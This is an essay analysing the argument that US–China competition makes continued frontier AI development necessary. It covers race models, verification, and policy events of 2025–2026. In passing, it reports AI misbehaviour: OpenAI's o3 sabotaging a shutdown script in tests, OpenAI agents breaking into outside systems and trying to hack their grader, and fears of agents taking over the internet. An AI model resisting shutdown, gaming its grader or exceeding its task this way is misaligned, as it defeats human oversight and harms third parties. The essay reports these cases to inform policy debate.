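Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reject the argument but give a fair numerical version of it. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. They consider domination by China as bad as loss of control. Leaders who care above all about their country's survival would build a superintelligence, even though it might kill everyone.

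### Would a lead be decisive?

Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman point out that such an advantage requires a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It also requires a way to defeat nuclear weapons, because a country that can still retaliate is not at anyone's mercy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung review the arguments on both sides in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines or build a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even efforts directed by a superintelligence.

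So far no lead in AI has lasted long. According to Epoch AI, a research group, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted by Business Today (2026), said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. It also said the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, which contradicts Epoch AI. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of measure, since a small difference in score can represent months of work.

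The strongest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is open-weight, which means anyone can download and run it. In October 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it ranked behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The American companies soon pulled ahead again. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models lagged by four months on average.

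China has therefore recovered from every American lead so far, though it has seldom if ever passed the United States. People who expect a decisive lead can reply that the past is a poor guide once AI speeds up its own development. The researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that, without an agreement to slow down, AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress. This would be a large military advantage, but perhaps not a decisive one, since the Soviet Union survived four years of American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

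Dodge and Hochberg give the example of Anthropic, which disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. The company gave selected defenders access first, which in their view only delayed the spread of the capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates how long such a delay might last. A lead of that length is valuable to a country that is about to fight, but it is temporary.

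Katzke and Futerman's main objection is that a decisive lead would also make the race more dangerous. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project finished, even at some risk of nuclear war. The United States could avoid this only if China failed to see the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win. But the race argument assumes that China sees the stakes, and a project that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. If China has reason to expect victory, the United States cannot count on winning.

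### Will China refuse to stop?

Dodge and Hochberg accept that China favours international rules on AI but think it does so in bad faith. They argue that Beijing intends to cheat and, because it is behind, gains from anything that slows the leader. They compare the expected cheating with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms control agreements.

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the idea that China is racing at all. In *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree, noting that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in competitive policies, and that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons.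 The United States has also repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which a government convinced that a lead was decisive would hardly do. For instance, it let Nvidia sell its H200 to China under certain conditions.

But the race argument can work even if China has no plan to reach superintelligence first, because Chinese companies would probably keep improving their models during an American pause. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects wrote of an earlier Kimi model that Moonshot was "going toe to toe with Anthropic and OpenAI" with far fewer resources. Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding matters more for a mutual limit, because a government that has not staked its future on superintelligence should be easier to persuade to accept one. Rendall and colleagues warn that China's position could change if American leaders keep insisting that the two countries are in a race.

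The historian Niall Ferguson wants to try persuasion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution paper, he compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s, when Washington and Moscow raced to build nuclear weapons. After the Cuban Missile Crisis they negotiated limits despite their hostility, and he proposes a similar détente based on AI arms control.

### Whom would a limit slow?

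Dodge and Hochberg expect a treaty to bind only the side with independent courts, which is a serious objection to an agreement without inspections. The objection is less useful for judging how far ahead China would get, which depends partly on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly used Western models' outputs to train R1, the model that wiped about $589 billion off Nvidia's market value in one day in January 2025. They describe this as a Chinese strategy of using American models to train open ones, which then undercut the American companies. They also cite reports that customers in China used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service to train models for sale, even after OpenAI had nominally barred access from the region. Lambert of Interconnects gives more credit to engineering,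 and describes the earlier Kimi model as the work of a laboratory that scaled up known methods well.

If copying American models through distillation explains much of China's progress, an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies would catch up with the last American model, but they could not easily get past it by copying. People who attribute China's progress to distillation therefore have less reason to fear a pause than people who credit Chinese engineers.

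Chip controls also affect the comparison. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced chips, cloud access to those chips, and the tools to make them. They admit that existing controls leak. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that reportedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted chips through the cloud. Still, Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West could keep its hold on the key technologies for five to ten years.

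The United States can tighten these controls whether or not it slows its own companies. If it did both, it would lose less of its lead than if it only slowed down, but China would probably be less willing to sign an agreement with a country that was cutting off China's supply of chips.

### Can anyone check compliance?

According to Dodge and Hochberg, one model can do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins on the same day, and an inspector would see no change. This is a good argument against a treaty on how people use AI, but a weaker one against a limit on training, because training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of chips in buildings that satellites can see.

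Katzke and Futerman concede that Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use technologies rules out arms control for AI in general. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian work, and that the economy would not yet depend on it. Besides satellites, they suggest verifying compliance through whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips. Each country could keep its military AI out of the data centres it opened to inspection, so inspectors would learn few secrets.

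They are probably too optimistic about how easily inspectors could identify such a project. Companies train their most capable models to sell to ordinary customers, and from outside the next product may look the same as an attempt at superintelligence. A workable limit would have to cover every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, so both countries would have to give up more. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers learned to train models across many scattered sites or with far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspection therefore looks more promising for a pause of some years than for a permanent ban.

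Inspection need not be perfect, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that the case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They reject that assumption. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government does better by holding back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival is also holding back is above one in nine.

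The threshold is low because the payoff for mutual restraint is ten times the payoff for mutual racing. A government that expected to win the race safely would assign different payoffs.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also sits badly with their view of inspection. They say that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, yet they want the United States to control chips that are already in circulation, along with cloud access to them. A government able to do that could count much of what a treaty would need to count. (A footnote says that Claude largely wrote the part of the article that covers verification and chip controls, from ideas it had developed in conversation with one of the authors.)

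### Can the winner control what it builds?

Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously and treats it as a reason to race. He argues that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use some of its advantage to work on safety at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

For this to work, the United States must get far enough ahead without provoking an attack, and its leaders must then be willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would slow down, since it has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what people want. The lead is small by Aschenbrenner's standard. If it is three to seven months, the United States could not pause for longer than that without losing it, and no one knows whether a pause that short would be enough.

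Current models give some cause for concern. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite tests by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Rendall and colleagues point to investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get the rewards they are trained on. These failures make it hard to assume that the winner of a hurried race could control a superintelligence, though they do not prove that control would be impossible.

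Katzke and Futerman also argue that a system able to defeat China's armed forces would give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, making a coup much easier. They add that racing in secret would leave less time to prevent a coup.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take a third position in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect major powers to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, because each could sabotage the others' projects, for example with cyberattacks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They stress that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not urging anyone to attack. A rival that would not stop voluntarily might then stop for fear of sabotage, without anyone having to trust a treaty.

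Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme, and Stuxnet, which barely reduced Iran's output of enriched uranium, is a reason for doubt. States could also strike data centres, but they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looked harmless, unless the rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. A state also has to find a project before it can threaten it. Deterrence therefore requires much of the same monitoring as a treaty, but done by spies without the other side's consent.

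### What the race models show

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each is randomly assigned a capability between zero and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

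A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity", so with an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Cutting precautions slightly makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its victory more likely to end in disaster. The team keeps cutting until the two effects balance.

The maximum capability determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If it is 1, so that both count for about the same, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

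| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Danger falls with lower enmity, meaning that the teams mind less about losing. In these cases it also rises with the number of teams, and it is lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, because a bigger lead makes the winner more careful. But with an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

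The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, in which each firm responds to the current state of the race. At middling levels of risk, both racing and holding back are stable. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, because each firm would rather slow down to protect its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh studied firms but think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

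Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that knowledge about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. But in the older model, a team can use what it knows only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival slow down and do the same.

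Even then, better monitoring does not always help. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a firm that stops can never restart and that each firm doubts whether its rival is rational. If trust is low, the firms race until a disaster occurs. If trust is moderate, quicker detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

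Other models reach opposite conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race if the winner's prize is large enough, however terrible the disaster would be. The conclusions differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about the prize, the risk and the rival's response.

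### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice to slow down depends on the rival. Suppose that slowing down would cut the chance of a disaster from 10 to 5 per cent, and that the disaster would do 100 units of harm. The expected gain is 5 per cent of 100, or 5 units. Suppose that slowing down would also raise the chance of a rival lead by 30 percentage points, and that a rival lead would do 40 units of harm. The expected loss is 30 per cent of 40, or 12 units. On these numbers, a government that is certain its rival will carry on should carry on too.

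Now let q be the probability that the rival also slows down, in which case the government keeps its lead. The expected loss falls to 12 × (1 − q). If the danger comes only from the government's own AI, the government gains 5 from slowing down whatever the rival does. Slowing down is then the better choice when 5 is greater than 12 × (1 − q), that is, when q exceeds 7/12, or about 58 per cent.

An AI that escaped control in one country would probably endanger the other as well. If the chance of disaster falls only when both countries slow down, the expected gain from slowing down is 5 × q. Slowing down is then worthwhile when 5 × q is greater than 12 × (1 − q), which requires q to exceed 12/17, or about 71 per cent.

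The thresholds move a long way when the costs change.

| Assumption | Threshold for q if the gain does not depend on the rival | Threshold for q if both must slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster costs 100, rival lead costs 40 | 58% | 71% |
| Disaster costs 300, rival lead costs 40 | Slowing always pays | 44% |
| Disaster costs 100, rival lead costs 20 | 17% | 55% |

If both countries must slow down and q is zero, slowing down loses 12 however bad the disaster would be. This is the case described in the race-necessity claim. But q depends partly on what the government does. It can offer a mutual limit, accept inspections and make its own restraint conditional on its rival's. The rival's response would improve the government's estimate of q.

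## What the race argument has done to limits on frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

Whether a country benefits from slowing down depends partly on what its rival would accept, and its government can find that out only by asking. From 2025 to the summer of 2026, the Trump administration mostly cited the rivalry with China as a reason to remove domestic limits on AI. When the heads of the leading AI companies asked for a slower pace in September 2026, officials responded with the same argument.

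### The Action Plan and the state laws

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the federal government had one notable rule for frontier AI, a 2023 order by President Biden that required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked it on his first day. Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which led in July to a national strategy, the AI Action Plan. The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a programme of deregulation, faster permits, government purchasing and export controls, all meant to secure American dominance. The plan also told agencies to test frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on controlling AI, but it placed no duties on the companies.

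The administration and its allies also tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations as part of a budget bill. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In the Action Plan, the administration then told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws, again citing the race with America's adversaries. In 2026 the White House proposed a law that would override state rules without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) still classed it as a proposal in July.

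A single national rule, even one as strict as any state's, would resolve companies' fair complaint about having to follow fifty sets of rules. The race argument is a weak reason to make that national rule lighter. California's law of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it is hard to see how that would make the United States lose its lead.

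### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for models that could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. In April 2025 the company added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

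Anthropic already had a similar clause in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy. But in 2023 it had promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It gave up that promise on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its limits on military use. The revision did not change those limits. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the stricter safeguards are now recommendations. Anthropic would still delay a model if it had a significant lead and saw a serious risk of catastrophe. In return for the looser rules, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

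Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training while its competitors continued. He may be right about the effect of one company stopping. But the leading American developers are usually close together, so the condition about a significant lead will seldom apply. If companies have clauses that let them relax their safeguards because of a competitor, one developer can also do so because of a second, and a third can then cite them both.

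The competitors in these clauses could be anyone, including another American company. Congress could address competition between American companies without China's help, by binding all American developers at once. Anthropic has asked for such laws, which fits its argument better than a policy of matching the least careful competitor.

### Amodei's call of 12 September

Two events in the late summer changed the debate. OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had broken into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Mok (2026) reports in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within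 a decade at more than 10 per cent.

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. His first reason was that AI had been helping to build its successors since about the summer, which made progress drastically faster. His second was that the OpenAI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

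Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
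3. The United States and its allies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

The plan depended on not falling behind China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Amodei thought those projects would then either take the risks that American companies were avoiding or allow China to dominate democracies militarily. He also asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

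Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Epoch AI estimates that China lags by an average of seven months. Under this condition, American companies could take that extra time only if the United States first widened its lead or China also agreed to slow down. His third step, which he expected to be among the hardest, is therefore more important than its place in the list suggests.

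Bauschard, who writes about education and coaches debaters, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but objects that Amodei never explains what kind of lead would let China dominate anyone. A country might have the best model but too few factories to make drones. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI will obey China. This second criticism is a little unfair, since Amodei covered both possibilities.

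### Support from competitors, refusal from Washington

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that he also promised to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right direction. Mok thought the timing looked almost coordinated and stressed that all these men had large financial and political stakes in the debate as well as fears about safety.

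Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He said the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but named no rules, and that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He also thought that winning would help to deal with the risks. That assumes the winner can control the AI it builds, which Amodei and Altman had just said they could not yet promise.

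Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, shifted his position in two days. On 13 September he wanted "some guardrails" and a meeting with the industry, but did not want to lose America's edge over China. On 15 September he said that a moratorium would lose the country that edge and that companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters reports recounted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they built but also put staying ahead of China first.

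Amodei's essay limited any slowdown to the size of the American lead and did not propose a moratorium, so he had already answered Johnson's objection that the country would fall behind. A critic could still argue that nobody knows the size of the lead well enough to stay within it, and that a slowdown is hard to reverse once regulators are running it. Neither Trump nor Johnson made either argument in public.

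### How Beijing read the slowdown

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay almost as if it were White House policy. The telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang told the state-run Global Times that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation but wanted to restrict its chips, computing power and models in the meantime.

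Two days later the same newspaper argued that Amodei and Johnson only appeared to disagree. According to Qi, Chinese experts thought both wanted to contain China, one by slowing everybody down and the other by racing ahead. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought Americans were assuming that others would treat them the way Americans would treat others.

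The Global Times had a motive to present the proposal this way, since China wants American chips. But its reading is not a distortion, because Amodei's essay did combine a request for restraint with measures to widen the American lead. Even a Chinese official who fully believed the warnings about the danger could see the plan as asking China to accept permanent second place. Amodei might reply that without export controls the United States has no lead that would give it time to work on safety. Both points are reasonable, so an offer would have to specify what China would get in return.

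The foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised fear-mongering and vicious competition and asked for the joint development of AI for good.

### The Washington summit and the White House accord

Xi Jinping began a visit to Washington on 24 September and said in his opening remarks that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI always under human control. The governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups. The official Chinese account, in Beijing Review's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), emphasised a stable relationship between the two powers.

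A channel for incidents does not limit anything, but it could help with a problem in every version of the race argument, because officials who discuss accidents regularly will learn how worried the other side is. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had praised AI's value for global competition so often that strong joint action would be very difficult. The two governments planned a follow-up exchange for November, the month Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI in Shenzhen.

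On 29 September, three days after Xi went home, Trump brought the AI companies to the White House. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack into systems without authorization. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor checks it again, and a committee of the company's board oversees them all.

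The accord contains no penalty and no limit on pace. The signatories accepted that governments might turn the measures into law, but Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally binding" and that the companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it and called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to the president's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read this as a declaration that the job was done.

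Outside auditing fared better that month than any other part of Amodei's proposal. Six competitors accepted it, and it slowed none of them relative to the others or to China. But the accord relies on executives to act on safety concerns raised inside their companies. On the day it was signed, as Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed such concerns months before the company's agents started breaking into other organisations' computers.

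### A ban, an essay in Qiushi and a second outline

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed traits that might lead to it. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objected in its headline that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill has not become law. In November Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That ban overlaps with Amodei's first worry, so it may find more support.

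The race argument is strongest against a ban that covers only American companies, because a Chinese company could build what the law forbids. It would be weaker if China were considering similar limits. In November Qiushi, the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that a runaway increase in AI's intelligence could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear so far in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Earlier that month China's economic planning agency had promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

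The Qiushi essay does not set policy, and Chinese companies have kept releasing more capable models. Still, the essay makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders don't recognise the danger or would never discuss a limit. An American who distrusts Beijing could answer that a country in second place loses nothing by worrying aloud about the race. The way to find out whether the concern is sincere would be to propose a specific limit with inspections and see whether China negotiates the details or changes the subject.

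In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general rule on pace. He said Anthropic would begin to follow parts of the framework voluntarily. He again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and still wanted to keep the export controls while the United States sought an agreement with China. He also praised the new channel for reporting incidents.

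The best-known advocate of slowing down accepts the claim that the race makes continued AI development necessary, and he limits his own proposal accordingly. Anthropic takes the same position in its published policy on China, arguing that democracies must lead in AI.

Lifland (2026), who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, thinks in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this cannot work. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume at the slowest speed that kept them ahead. The plan has a drawback, since Chinese companies would be catching up during the talks. But it includes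 the step that Truman's advisers left out in 1950, and it limits the damage if China refuses.

Support for some kind of pacing has lasted longer than Johnson or the Global Times might have expected. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI still wanted it in December.

### Security reasons and commercial ones

Competition was the stated reason for most of the refusals and retreats, although not always competition with China.

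| Limit | What became of it by December 2026 | Was competition the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on reporting large models | Revoked | Partly, in the name of American leadership |
| State AI laws | Congress declined to override them in 2025; the White House still wanted to | Yes, with China |
| OpenAI's safety requirements | Weakened by the competitor clause | Yes, with any developer |
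| Anthropic's promise to pause | Weakened | Yes, with any developer |
| A slower pace for the whole industry | Refused by Trump and Johnson | Yes, with China |
| Monitoring and outside auditors | Voluntary | No, Trump trusted the companies to police themselves |
| Ban on superintelligence | Introduced, not enacted | Johnson's objection to any moratorium covers it |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | Adopted | No |

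Companies also profit from fewer limits, and some of them have worked hard to spread the race argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang bought a full page in The Washington Post the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, to tell Trump that America must win the "AI War". Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI and later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The investor Marc Andreessen named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. Both men had a financial interest in the conclusion, which does not make them wrong but is a reason to check their claims about China against evidence from people without one.

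Advocates of slowing down have commercial interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. A slower industry would suit the company in the lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also pointed out that Anthropic competes with the Chinese open-source models that tighter chip controls would hold back.

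Most of these positions fit both a security motive and a commercial one, so they are weak evidence of which came first. Cases where the two motives conflict are more useful. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its public share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", and that no amount of competitive pressure from other American companies should justify recklessness. That is some evidence of sincerity, though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Chip exports are a clearer case. The Trump administration told American developers that they could not risk slowing down, but it loosened the export controls that were slowing China, a decision that fits an interest in Nvidia's sales better than it fits the race argument.
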